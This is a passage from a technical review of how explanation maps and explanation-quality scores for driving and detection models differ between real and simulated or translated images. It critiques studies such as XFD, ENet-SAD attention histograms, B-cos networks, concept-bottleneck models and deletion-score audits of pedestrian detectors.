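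The ten runs also test only one trained copy of each policy. They show how consistently that copy drives, but not how much retraining would change the results, which can be a lot in reinforcement learning. The gap on real roads is probably too large to be due to chance, but testing two or three more copies would give a better estimate of its size.

### Whether stable maps explain the better driving

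Yao and colleagues show the three policies' explanation maps for simulated and real views. They describe the basic policy's map as drifting away from the lane on real images, the teacher's as scattered over the background, and XFD's as staying on the lane edges and obstacles in both domains. They present this comparison only as images and do not report how similar the maps are, how many frames they compared, or how much the similarity varies.

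Measuring how stable the maps are between real and simulated images would take little extra equipment. A motion-capture system recorded the robot's position throughout the real runs, so the simulator could draw the view from the same positions to produce matched pairs of images. The loss already contains a formula for comparing two maps, and applying it to these pairs for all three policies would show whether XFD's maps really are the most stable.

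Even a good score would partly reflect the training, because the loss penalises map weight outside the regions the teacher relies on most. The DeepLIFT map would probably be concentrated whether or not this improved the policy's driving. A fairer test would compute the maps with a method not used in training.

It is also not yet clear that the explanations caused the better driving. XFD differs from its teacher in its frequency changes, blending, extra loss terms and use of a teacher, and Yao and colleagues did not test these differences separately. They also used a replay scheme that shows the policy more near-collisions and successful avoidances, but did not make clear whether the other policies had it.

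The frequency changes might be enough without explanation maps. *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (2021) mixes the amplitudes of different images while keeping the phase, and *FOUND* (2025) does the same for object detection. Neither uses explanation maps. XFD has not been compared with a version that applies the same frequency changes evenly across the image and has no map terms in the loss. Another useful control would blend with the teacher's map for an unrelated image. If either version drove as far as XFD on the real roads, the explanations would be unnecessary.

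Yao and colleagues accept that a plausible map does not guarantee good driving and that they have not shown a general causal link. In an experiment with real images, a plausible map accompanied poor steering. Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, prepared a steering network for Australian roads in four ways and measured how much of its map weight fell on the left side of the road, where Australians drive. A network trained only on mirrored American footage had the largest share there, 75 per cent, but steered worst of the four, with a mean squared error of 930. After further training on Australian footage, its share on the left fell to 53 per cent and its error fell to 3.5, the lowest of the four.

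## Internal attention maps and models with built-in explanations

Some of the DFF between a real and a synthetic frame is noise from the counterfactual search. Reading the map directly from the network's activations avoids this noise, as does using a model that produces an explanation while computing its output. Both approaches always give the same map for the same image. Hardly anyone has compared these maps on matched frames, so it is unknown whether they also change less between real and synthetic footage.

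Researchers use the term "attention map" for the strength of a layer's activations, for the weights a network learns to put on regions of the image, and even for ordinary Grad-CAM maps, so readers cannot tell from the term alone how a map was made.

### Activation maps in a lane-segmentation network

*A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations* (Park, Pahk and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of real and simulated roads. It scores the realism of simulated image sets using attention maps from ENet-SAD, a small network that detects lane lines. SAD stands for self-attention distillation, a training method in which each layer learns to imitate the attention map of the next layer. The usual score, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares two sets of images using features from a network trained to classify everyday photographs. Park and colleagues argued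 that such features represent lanes poorly.

Their method has five steps.

1. Run ENet-SAD on an image and take the activations of one of its encoder blocks, E2, E3 or E4 (the last).
2. At each location, square the activations and add them up across the channels.
3. Enlarge the result and turn it into positive weights that add up to 1. Location i gets the weight exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T), where yᵢ is its sum from the second step and T, set to 10, evens out the weights.
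4. Convert the weights to whole numbers from 0 to 255 and count the pixels at each value. Leave out the values up to 100, because most pixels are close to zero.
5. Average these histograms over all the images in a set, and calculate the correlation between the averages for two sets.

The real images came from a test road in Korea, and the simulated ones from a CARLA map of a real test road. Park and colleagues used the simulated images both as they were and after DCLGAN, an image-translation network, made them look more like photographs. The table shows how similar each simulated set is to the real images.

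| Image set | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real images | 0.961 | 0.976 | 0.989 |
| CARLA, made more realistic | 0.890 | 0.959 | 0.972 |
| CARLA, plain | 0.916 | 0.864 | 0.882 |
| Random noise | 0.726 | 0.451 | 0.496 |

At the last encoder, DCLGAN closed about 84 per cent of the gap between the plain simulator images and the second set of real ones. The same group had already found that DCLGAN brought lane recognition in CARLA close to its real-world level, so DCLGAN improved both the score and the model's performance.

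With only two simulated sets to rank, however, a useless score would have a 50% chance of putting them in the right order. E2 puts them in the wrong order. Park and colleagues plausibly explain that this encoder has learned less about lanes, but they already knew from FID which set should rank first. They report neither a measure of spread nor the number of images, and none of the images contained vehicles.

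Unlike the DFF experiments, the study also compares real images with each other. Two sets of photographs score 0.989, which indicates that 0.972 is high. But this baseline applies only to whole sets and does not show how much the map varies between two photographs of the same street.

A histogram also discards location. Suppose an image has four cells, two of sky and two of lane line. On the real image, the lane cells have weights of 220 and 150 and the sky cells have weights of 0. On the simulated image, the sky cells have weights of 220 and 150 and the lane cells have weights of 0. The two histograms are identical, so their correlation is 1, although the network's strongest response has moved from the road to the sky. Park and colleagues chose attention maps partly because they contain spatial information, but the fourth step discards it.

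The score measures only how concentrated the maps are. A simulated image scores well if its map has about as many high- and mid-valued pixels as a real one, regardless of where those pixels are. Random noise scores about 0.5 at the last encoder, so 0.88 is less impressive than it looks.

Like EigenCAM maps, these maps do not show whether a strong response affected the output. Comparing them cell by cell on matched frames would restore the location information, but someone would still have to alter the highlighted regions to test whether the predicted lane lines depend on them.

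### Attention masks for translated images

Lambertenghi and Stocco did take location into account in their 2024 study of image translation. They tested a vehicle detector on 1,064 image pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI, and a lane-keeping network on 197 image pairs from a one-sixteenth-scale car and its simulator. Their "attention maps" are Grad-CAM maps. They made a mask of the pixels with more than half the maximum intensity, and defined the attention error as the share of pixels on which it differs from a mask of the labelled vehicles or lanes.

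The attention error is a localisation score, so different maps can have the same error. For a car that covers 1,000 pixels, the Grad-CAM mask could cover exactly the left half in the photograph and exactly the right half in the translated image. Both masks would differ from the label on 500 pixels, so the attention error would be the same even though the masks share no pixels.

For lane keeping, Lambertenghi and Stocco found no statistically significant difference between the attention errors on real images and those from three of the six translators. For vehicle detection, all six translators apparently differed significantly from real images. (Lambertenghi and Stocco write that there was no significant difference, but they report p-values below 0.05, which indicate that there was one, and a difference fits the rest of their argument.) One of the six, a CycleGAN near the end of its training,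 still gave prediction errors that matched those on real images. By then the detector's boxes were about as accurate on the CycleGAN's images as on photographs, but the detector's Grad-CAM maps still fell on the vehicles to a different extent.

The image-quality scores support the same conclusion. The score that best tracked the detector's prediction error measures only how well the translation preserves vehicles. Its correlation with that error was between 0.15 and 0.57, depending on the translator. Its correlation with attention error was between −0.08 and −0.24, so frames with better-preserved vehicles tended to have slightly larger attention errors. Lambertenghi and Stocco acknowledge that this is the wrong direction. Selecting translated frames by this score would probably make the detections more realistic, but not the attention maps.

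### Two robot studies outside driving

Robotics researchers have made similar comparisons indoors. *SIM2REALVIZ* (Jaunet, Bono and colleagues, 2021) presents a visual tool for inspecting a network that estimates a robot's position in an office building. The network was trained on 60,000 images rendered from a 3D scan of the building, so each real view has a simulated match.

To make its most useful map, the tool pastes a 40-by-40-pixel patch of the simulated view into the real one, runs the network again, and records whether the position estimate improves. An improvement suggests that the difference between the real and simulated patches caused part of the error. Unlike a plain comparison of activations, this test shows how a mismatch at one location affects the output. The same test would be easy to run on KITTI and Virtual KITTI, using the steering angle in place of the robot's position.

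Another map in the tool shows the distance between the network's last-layer features for the two views at each location. It highlighted a bicycle that was in the scan but no longer in the building, and a badly rendered fire extinguisher. Jaunet and colleagues deleted objects from two highlighted areas of the simulator and trained a new network on fresh images. The highlighted differences then spread more evenly over the building, although retraining the network may have caused some of the change. This is a rare case of researchers using such a map to repair a simulator.

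The evidence from a second robot simulator is much more limited. In *Unreal Robotics Lab*, Embley-Riches, Liu and colleagues (2025) photographed a hallway with a traffic cone and rebuilt it in their simulator. They then made Grad-CAM and EigenCAM maps of both images, using a different network for each method. The maps mostly highlighted the cone and the far end of the corridor in both images, but the researchers judged this by eye on one pair. They also measured how similar the networks' features were between real and simulated images in three scenes. The similarity averaged 0.71, where 1 means identical direction, but they did not measure it between two photographs for comparison.

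### How a B-cos network explains its output

An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A B-cos neuron also takes into account how closely the input resembles the weights:

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here x is the input, ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between them. The exponent makes the neuron respond weakly unless x and ŵ point in nearly the same direction. Training with B = 2, a typical choice, therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the task, which makes the resulting maps readable.

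For any one image, the cosine is a number, and multiplying the weights by it gives effective weights, so each layer acts on that image as a matrix. The product of these matrices is a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x)x. A pixel's contribution is its effective weight times its value, summed over the colour channels. Böhle and colleagues explain that many ordinary networks also reduce to a linear map for each image, but these networks add constants that the map leaves out, and their weights are usually hard to interpret. B-cos networks have no such constants, so the contributions add up to the output.

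If the B-cos maps for a matched pair differ, the difference may come from the pixel values as well as the effective weights. For example, a neuron with two inputs might have ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2. On the real image, the inputs are (3, 4), which point in the same direction as ŵ, so the cosine is 1. The contributions are 1.8 and 3.2, for an output of 5. On the synthetic image, the inputs are (4, 3) and the cosine is 0.96, so the effective weights fall to 0.576 and 0.768, and both contributions are about 2.3.

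The first input's contribution has risen by more than a quarter, although its effective weight has fallen. Someone who compared only the contribution maps would conclude that the neuron now relies more on the first input, even though the weights show a small, uniform drop. A study of matched driving frames should report both contributions and weights, and it would still need pairs of real photographs as a baseline.

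The contributions in a B-cos map sum exactly to the model's output, but they don't predict how that output would change if the scene changed. The effective weights depend on the image, so removing a pedestrian also changes the weights on the road around her. A B-cos map may therefore highlight different pixels from a counterfactual map.

Böhle and colleagues tested B-cos networks on image classification, where the best ones exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A B-cos driving model might not have to be trained from scratch. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts a trained classifier by removing its constants, raising B from 1 to 2, and training it further. Two networks converted this way matched the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch, and got there 4.7 and 9 times faster. Because the conversion changes the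 weights, the explanations describe the converted network, and a manufacturer that wanted to rely on them would have to put that network in the car.

### A steering network that weights regions

Attention can also be a working part of a driving model. *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, 2020) presents a steering network trained in CARLA that divides each image into 48 fixed, overlapping regions, from halves of the image down to small squares. Convolutional layers extract features from each region. An attention layer then gives the regions weights that add up to 1, and the network calculates the steering angle from the weighted sum of the features. Each of four commands (follow the lane, go straight, turn left, turn right) has its own attention layer, so one image can have four attention maps.

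The network completed 84 per cent of CARLA's benchmark drives, compared with 69 per cent for a version without attention. It mostly attended to places where a driver might look. When given the command to turn right, for example, it usually gave more weight to the lower part of the image, where the right-hand kerb leads into the turn.

Even with attention, the model performed worse in an unfamiliar town within the simulator. On the hardest task, driving among traffic and pedestrians, its success rate fell from 89 per cent under the training conditions to 40 per cent in a town it had not seen. Without attention, the rate fell from 79 to 18 per cent. Cultrera and colleagues show examples of the attention maps but do not measure whether the maps changed between towns. Measuring this would be a useful first test, because the graphics engine and camera stay the same and only the streets differ.

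The weights would suit a comparison of matched frames. There are always 48 of them and they add up to 1, so a difference between two maps means that attention has moved, whereas DFF also rises when the whole map gets stronger. But a large weight on a region with weak features has little effect on the steering, and later layers may ignore the features. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) dealt with this in an earlier steering network by adding a second stage that keeps only the highlighted regions that affect the output. Böhle and colleagues note a further problem in transformers, a more recent type of network built from attention layers. Deep layers mix information from across the image, so a high weight may no longer refer to the place where it appears.

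### Prototype and concept models

Some models have built-in explanations that use comparisons or words. A prototype network, such as the one in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018), compares parts of an image with typical parts it has learned for each class and adds up the evidence. A concept-bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "red light" or "pedestrian", and then calculates its output from them.

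No published study seems to have run a B-cos, prototype or concept-bottleneck model on both real and synthetic driving images and compared its explanations. *Mechanism Parity* (Safaei and colleagues) tests three frozen models, but they are ordinary networks. Such a study could use two existing datasets. BDD-OIA has about 23,000 real dashcam images labelled with 21 concepts and four actions (forward, stop, left and right). *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces SDD-OIA, a rendered counterpart with the same concepts, actions and traffic rules.

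They built it to study reasoning shortcuts, in which a model gets the right answer from the wrong concepts. For example, a model may label a pedestrian as a red light because both mean the car must stop. The action is correct, and the explanation sounds sensible but is false. The mistake becomes dangerous if the rules change, as when an ambulance may cross on red in an emergency.

Such errors were common on the rendered images. Bortolotti and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections. A concept-bottleneck model scored 0.61 on concepts and 0.60 on actions. An ordinary network scored 0.93 on actions, but only 0.44 on concepts extracted from it afterwards. The built-in explanation was more accurate, but the comparison is uneven because only the concept-bottleneck model was trained with concept labels, on about 700 examples. Two other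 models with built-in concepts, trained without concept labels, scored 0.49 and 0.46, so the labels may have helped more than the architecture.

Bortolotti and colleagues ran these experiments only on the rendered set. Other researchers have used one set or the other, with different models:

- *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) tests its model on the real images.
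- Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, also use the real images, and their model identifies each concept by its distance from a prototype, the average of a few labelled examples.
- *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) uses the rendered images and finds that extra training helps models recognise concepts in unfamiliar images, but struggles to teach them the traffic rules.

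Comparing these scores would not isolate the effect of the images, because the models and their training also differ. A proper test would train one concept-bottleneck model on the real images, freeze it, and run it on both sets, checking first whether it confuses the same concepts in each. If it misclassified pedestrians as red lights in the photographs but not in the renderings, a tester working only in simulation would miss the fault.

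SDD-OIA's images are not matched frame by frame with BDD-OIA's, but its generator renders each scene from a list of concepts. One could give the generator the labels of a real image and get a scene with the same contents, though not the same street or camera position. This would be enough to compare explanations that list concepts, but not heat maps. With a model like Andolfi and Giunchiglia's, one could also measure whether rendered pedestrians are further from a prototype made from photographs than real pedestrians are.

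Nobody has done this, partly because labels are scarce. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) notes that very few real datasets label concepts, and offers synthetic benchmarks instead. These make it easier to tell whether a failure comes from the model or its data, but they cannot show whether the same failure would occur on a real road.

### Equally good models with different explanations

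Most of these proposals involve training a new model or altering an old one, which can change the explanations even if the images stay the same. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the explanations change. It used 2,131 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, and described each scene by its objects and their relative positions and movements. The models predicted the car's action, such as steering left at normal speed, and the study looked for the object that had caused that action.

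Spieker and colleagues trained 100 models made of decision trees and 116 graph neural networks, which take in all the objects at once. Models of the same type had the same training and validation scenes and differed only in the random choices made during training. All 100 tree models and 32 of the networks came within 5 per cent of the best of their type. For each scene, the researchers ranked some 40 features by their influence on each model and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the models rank the features identically and close to 0 if many models' rankings are unrelated.

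W averaged 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the networks. These values correspond to average rank correlations between pairs of models of about 0.31 and 0.04, so the order of features in one network is almost useless for predicting the order in another. The tree models' rankings were fairly similar for the few most influential features and differed mainly further down the list. An engineer who looks only at the top of the ranking would therefore see a more stable explanation than W suggests.

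Counting only correct predictions raised W to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the networks. The networks' increase may be an artefact. W is 1 when only one model is left and averages 0.5 for two unrelated rankings, so scenes that few networks got right would raise it. By a separate measure, the networks agreed less about the top features when they were correct.

These are rankings of features such as distance and direction of travel, not heat maps over pixels, and the study has no synthetic data. But a similar caution applies to images. With the road-reading copy of the steering network in *Mechanism Parity*, retraining changed the maps about as much as switching from real to generated frames did.

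If a team trains one model on real footage and another on synthetic footage, the models' explanations may disagree for reasons unrelated to the footage. Two models trained on the same real images might disagree just as much. The team would need to train several models on each kind of footage and check whether explanations differ more between the two groups than within them. Testing a single frozen model on matched real and synthetic frames avoids this problem, but the result holds only for that model, so the team would have to repeat the test after every retraining.

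## Explanation quality scores when the dataset changes

Matched real and synthetic frames exist for only a few streets. The two sets of images usually show different places, so a team can't subtract one explanation map from another. It can still score the maps on each set and compare the scores, but a score may change for reasons unrelated to the explanations. This problem is best documented for the deletion score, applied to pedestrians.

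### Why weak detections score well

Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, calculated the score as follows.

1. Crop the image around a detected pedestrian so that she fills about a ninth of the crop.
2. Run the detector on the crop and record its response. For each person it finds, multiply its confidence by the overlap between the new box and the original one, and keep the highest product.
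3. Compute an explanation map for the crop and rank the pixels by weight.
4. Turn the pixels black in 25 steps, highest weights first, and record the response after each step.
5. Plot the response against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve, scaled so that a response that stayed at 1 throughout would score 1.

A low score is supposed to mean a faithful map. (The paper's text puts the largest share removed at half of the crop, and its table of settings puts it at 0.3. The setting affects every score but was the same for both datasets.)

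But the curve starts at the detector's original response, so if that response is already low, there is little area to lose. The table gives three invented examples.

| Case | Start | ¼ of the way | ½ | ¾ | End | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong detection, good map | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weak detection, equally good map | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Weak detection, useless map | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

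In the first two cases the response falls in the same proportions, but the weak detection scores four times better. Even the useless map, whose highlighted pixels made no difference to the detector, scores better than the good map on the strong detection.

Dividing each score by the starting response would fix these examples, giving 0.31, 0.31 and 1, but it works badly when the starting response is close to zero. If the response starts at 0.02 and happens to rise to 0.03 after the first deletion, the corrected curve jumps to 150 per cent. Florez-Zela therefore used the corrected score only as a check.

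Text classifiers have a similar problem. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the best and worst possible values of a related score vary between models and between inputs. Rescaling the scores to the possible range changed which models appeared most faithful, but mostly preserved the ranking of the explanation methods. Raw scores are therefore safer for choosing between two methods on the same images than for comparing two sets of images.

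### Pedestrians in two real datasets

Florez-Zela's audit used one detector, YOLOv8s, trained on everyday photographs and left unchanged. The audit sampled 300 detected pedestrians each from PIE and JAAD, two video datasets filmed from moving vehicles, with equal numbers from the least confident, middle and most confident thirds of each dataset's detections. It explained each detection with D-RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and with EigenCAM, which shows the main pattern in a layer's activations.

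The average D-RISE deletion score rose from 0.083 in the least confident third to 0.200 in the most confident third in PIE, and from 0.039 to 0.161 in JAAD. Higher deletion scores normally indicate less faithful explanations, but these scores also rose with the detector's starting response (rank correlation 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 overall). Dividing each group's average score by its average starting response removes most of the trend, giving 0.25, 0.22 and 0.27 in PIE, from least to most confident, and 0.17, 0.15 and 0.22 in JAAD.

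The detector's full-frame confidence is a poor substitute for its starting response on the crop. Within the least confident third, full-frame confidence was almost unrelated to the deletion score, while the starting response still correlated with it at 0.73 in PIE and 0.80 in JAAD. Testers have to measure the starting response on the same crop they will delete pixels from.

Florez-Zela then sorted the pedestrians into five bins by starting response and compared the datasets within each bin. The table shows PIE's average score minus JAAD's, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. A positive gap means the explanations appear less faithful in PIE.

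| Starting response | Pedestrians (PIE / JAAD) | D-RISE gap | EigenCAM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 30 / 76 | 0.005 (−0.004 to 0.015) | 0.022 (0.000 to 0.044) |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 47 / 40 | 0.034 (0.013 to 0.055) | −0.003 (−0.047 to 0.040) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 69 / 61 | 0.043 (0.023 to 0.063) | 0.040 (−0.012 to 0.092) |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 122 / 81 | 0.048 (0.030 to 0.066) | 0.061 (0.002 to 0.120) |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 32 / 42 | 0.011 (−0.013 to 0.034) | −0.008 (−0.119 to 0.104) |

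For D-RISE, the gaps in the three middle bins remain significant after correction for the number of tests. In these bins, a randomly chosen pedestrian from PIE has a worse score than one from JAAD about 70 per cent of the time. Before matching, PIE's average was 0.048 higher than JAAD's. After matching, the average gap across the five bins, weighted by the number of pedestrians in each, is 0.033. So roughly a third of the original difference came from JAAD's weaker detections, and the rest came from something else.

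EigenCAM shows no significant gap in any bin, but its intervals in the central bins are two to three times as wide as D-RISE's, and each contains the D-RISE gap. The lack of a significant gap is therefore not evidence that EigenCAM is more stable across datasets. EigenCAM's scores also depend on detection strength (a correlation of 0.74), as expected if the dependence comes from the score rather than the explanation method.

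The remaining gap could come from how the scores are computed rather than from D-RISE explaining the detector less well in PIE. The response in the second step accepts any person whose box overlaps the original one. If a woman is walking beside a friend whose box overlaps hers by 0.3, and the detector finds the friend with a confidence of 0.9, the response is still 0.27 after the woman is completely blacked out. A dataset with more people walking close together would get worse scores for that reason alone. Clothing could also affect the scores, since blacking out a black coat changes the image very little. Florez-Zela looked at pedestrian size and occlusion, but the groups were too small to settle whether either explains the gap.

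The intervals may also be somewhat too narrow. The audit took one frame in ten along each pedestrian's track, so the same person can appear more than once, and the resampling does not seem to allow for this.

### What carries over to synthetic images

Both datasets are real footage, so the audit did not directly test simulation. Its warning about weak detections also applies there, because it follows from how the score is calculated. Detectors often do worse on kinds of images they weren't trained on. In *DrIFT* (2024), for example, models trained to spot drones in synthetic images lost much of their accuracy on real ones. If a detector trained on photographs responds weakly to a simulator's pedestrians, those weak responses will lower its deletion scores and make the explanations appear more faithful in the simulator.

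Matching detections on their starting response would remove this effect, but it would not make the two groups equally difficult, since *DrIFT* also found that the detectors' confidence became less reliable as the images changed. The same response of 0.6 might come from a clear view of a badly rendered pedestrian or a distant view of a real one.

The gaps do not generalize in size or direction, but they are still a reason for caution. Two real datasets differed by 0.03 to 0.05 at equal detection strength, so a gap of 0.04 between photographs and renderings would not be evidence that rendering was responsible. To know how large a gap is ordinary, a tester would need to score at least two real datasets with the same detector and settings.

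Matched frames would make a cleaner test. A car in KITTI and its copy in Virtual KITTI have nearly the same size, position and occlusion, so differences in deletion score at equal strength would come mainly from appearance. Nobody seems to have run this test.

The audit's results are more encouraging for choosing an explanation method. Over all 600 pedestrians, D-RISE had an average deletion score of 0.112 and EigenCAM 0.350, where lower is better. That difference is about four times the largest gap between the datasets, so D-RISE almost certainly scores better on both. However, part of its lead may come from the way it builds its maps, which is to black out parts of the crop and record the same response used to calculate the deletion score.

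### Black patches are not missing pedestrians

Deleting pixels produces images unlike any in the detector's training data. If the detector's response falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence it relied on or the unfamiliar black shape left behind. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, treats this as a basic weakness of faithfulness scores and shows that several of them rank the same explanation methods differently. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, adds that the results depend on the size of the deleted pieces and what replaces them.

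A deletion score also favours maps that concentrate on the few pixels to which the model is most sensitive. In a comparison of nine methods on 200 bird photographs in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a B-cos network had the second-best deletion score but the worst score for insertion, which adds the pixels back. (The methods explain different networks, so some of the difference may come from the networks themselves.)

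Florez-Zela deals with the problem by interpreting only differences between scores. This works if black patches disturb the detector equally in both datasets, which is doubtful when one is real and the other synthetic. Simulated images with deep, hard-edged shadows already contain large black areas, so a black patch may stand out less in them than in a hazy photograph.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model to fill the highlighted region with something more natural. In a comparison of real and synthetic footage, though, this would put generated pixels into the photographs and make them partly synthetic. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) rejects inpainting for a related reason: it would add the traces that the models under study look for. The paper instead copies the region from a paired image.

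A matched synthetic frame contains the same car as the real one, so copying the car's pixels from it would test whether the difference between the two versions affects the detector, not whether the car's presence does. Deleting the car requires an image of the same street without it. A simulator can render that image, but a real photograph can only be taken when the car is not there. If the car were replaced with a rendered background in the synthetic image and a black patch in the real one, the two scores would not be comparable.

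### Telling the domains apart from their attributions

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's attributions have the same distribution on old and new data, instead of scoring each explanation map. Attributions are the weights that an explanation assigns to the model's inputs.

1. Compute the attributions on data from the original domain that the model did not see in training.
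2. Compute them on the new data, with the same model.
3. Label the first group 0 and the second group 1, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the attributions alone.
4. Test the classifier on attributions held back from its training.

The classifier's performance is measured by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random example from the new data than to a random example from the old. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two datasets apart. If it can, its coefficients show which inputs have changed in importance. The method doesn't need matched examples or correct answers for the new data.

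Suppose a model adds two inputs, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and the new data swaps these ranges. The predictions still run from 1 to 3 with the same distribution, so monitoring them would not reveal the swap, but the attributions change. Measured from the original averages, the first input's contribution rises by 1, from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, and the second input's contribution falls by 1. If a third input changes but the model ignores it, the attributions stay the same. This would be useful in simulation, where many visible differences may not matter to the model.

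Most of the evidence comes from tabular data rather than images. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) trained a model on independent inputs and tested it on data in which two of them were increasingly correlated. A measure based on feature attributions had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the change, compared with 0.96 for a classifier that used the model's outputs and 0.18 for one that used the raw inputs.

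The low figure for raw inputs is partly due to the choice of classifier. Logistic regression adds up its inputs with fixed weights, so it can't detect a change in how two inputs vary together when each one's distribution stays the same. A more flexible classifier might have detected such a change. The correlations also measure how steadily a detector's reading rises as the change grows, not how small a change it can detect.

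Attributions were not the best measure in every comparison. In an experiment on American income records, Mougan Navarro gradually added people from an ethnic group absent from the training data. The attribution-based measure correlated with the group's share at 0.98, but an ordinary statistical test on the inputs reached 0.99. The classifier that used outputs did about as well as attributions for one type of model (0.96) and much worse for another (0.67).

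Mougan and colleagues and Mougan Navarro both acknowledge that it is an open question whether the method works on images. One difficulty is the number of inputs. The steering network described earlier takes 39,600 colour values, and a classifier trained on a few hundred maps of that size could easily miss a real change.

The opposite failure seems more likely with rendered images. Many explanation maps partly follow the image's edges and textures, so a classifier could identify the simulator from traces of its graphics. In *CARLA2Real* (2024), a network learned to separate CARLA frames from Cityscapes photographs by their pixels, and the task became harder after a translation tool made the CARLA frames look more real. A high AUC on attributions would therefore need to be compared with the AUC on maps from a copy of the model with scrambled weights, and with the AUC for two sets of photographs.

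A more practical version would first average each map within each scene class, as C-DFF does. Each frame would then be a row of 19 numbers, much like the records on which the method has worked. The classifier's coefficients would show whether sky or road helped it distinguish simulated frames from real ones. All frames from the same street would have to be in the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the classifier could succeed by recognising the street.

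Mougan and colleagues use Shapley values, whose sum changes with the model's output, so if the outputs for two examples differ, at least one attribution must differ too. Grad-CAM and counterfactual maps lack this property, and the method's guarantee would be weaker for most maps.

Even a reliable classifier would measure something different from DFF. Safaei and colleagues distinguish their paired design from the monitoring of explanation drift. Suppose, for example, that the weight moves from road to sky in half of the pairs and from sky to road in the other half. The model's evidence has changed in every pair, but the two collections of maps can have identical distributions, giving an AUC of 0.5. Conversely, if the synthetic streets contain more pedestrians than the real ones, the attributions will differ even though the model treats each pedestrian in the same way.

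*FMMO* (2026) combines explanation stability with tests of the inputs and estimates of performance, on the grounds that each is inadequate alone. The combination also makes sense for simulation, since a change in attributions does not necessarily mean the model has become less accurate.

### Readable rules on Cityscapes

Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, had already used a classifier to separate real from synthetic driving images by a model's behaviour. They examined the output of a segmentation network, rather than explanation maps, to see whether the network made the same kinds of mistakes on both types of image.

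The researchers used vid2vid, a network that turns label maps into video, to produce a synthetic version of each of 500 labelled Cityscapes frames. For every region the segmentation network marked out, they calculated 35 quantities, such as its size and the network's uncertainty along its edge and in its interior. They then used a program called SkopeRules to find readable rules that separated real regions from synthetic ones, one class at a time, and the best rules used a single condition.

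The rules separated real from synthetic images fairly accurately, and more accurately when restricted to regions that the network had got entirely wrong. On the first set of frames, most of the rules concerned the edges of regions, probably because vid2vid drew edges poorly. A second set contained 15,000 frames with labels produced by other networks. These frames followed one another more smoothly, which helped vid2vid produce better images. In a sample from this set, equal in size to the first set, the real and synthetic images were harder to separate, and the rules no longer concentrated on edges.

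The accuracy of a class's rules did not track the difference in segmentation quality between its real and synthetic versions. This supports the argument for looking beyond performance scores. But some of the separation may have little practical importance. For cars and people, segmentation quality on a real frame correlated at about 0.7 with quality on its synthetic version, so the synthetic frames still helped to show where the network would do badly. Rosenzweig and colleagues say that testing may not require closing the gap completely.

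Their experiment also lacks a comparison between two sets of real images. Photographs from two different cities might be nearly as easy to separate. They split the regions into training and test sets at random, so regions from neighbouring frames, or even the same frame, could appear in both.

### Localisation, robustness and complexity

There is less evidence on the other families of scores. For localisation, Lambertenghi and Stocco found that their attention error differed between photographs and translated simulator frames in vehicle detection. No published study seems to have compared robustness or complexity scores for explanation maps on real and synthetic driving images.

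The closest work alters real images instead. *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision* (Mastroianni and Sager-Müller, 2024) scored four explanation methods on Cityscapes street scenes and changed the brightness to test robustness. The table shows the results for cars.

| Method | Change with brightness (lower is better) | Strongest weights on the car (higher is better) | Concentration (higher is better) |
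|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.043 | 0.472 | 0.302 |
| Feature ablation | 0.199 | 0.929 | 0.258 |
| Input gradients | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.793 |
| LIME | 0.194 | 0.929 | 0.327 |

Feature ablation and LIME both hide regions of the image and observe the effect on the output. Input gradients had the best scores for robustness and concentration, but almost none of their strongest weights were on the car. This can happen partly because the robustness score averages the weights over the whole image before comparing the original with the altered version, so a map whose weight moved from the car to the sky could score perfectly. A map that is close to zero nearly everywhere will also have a stable average, even if its few bright pixels change.

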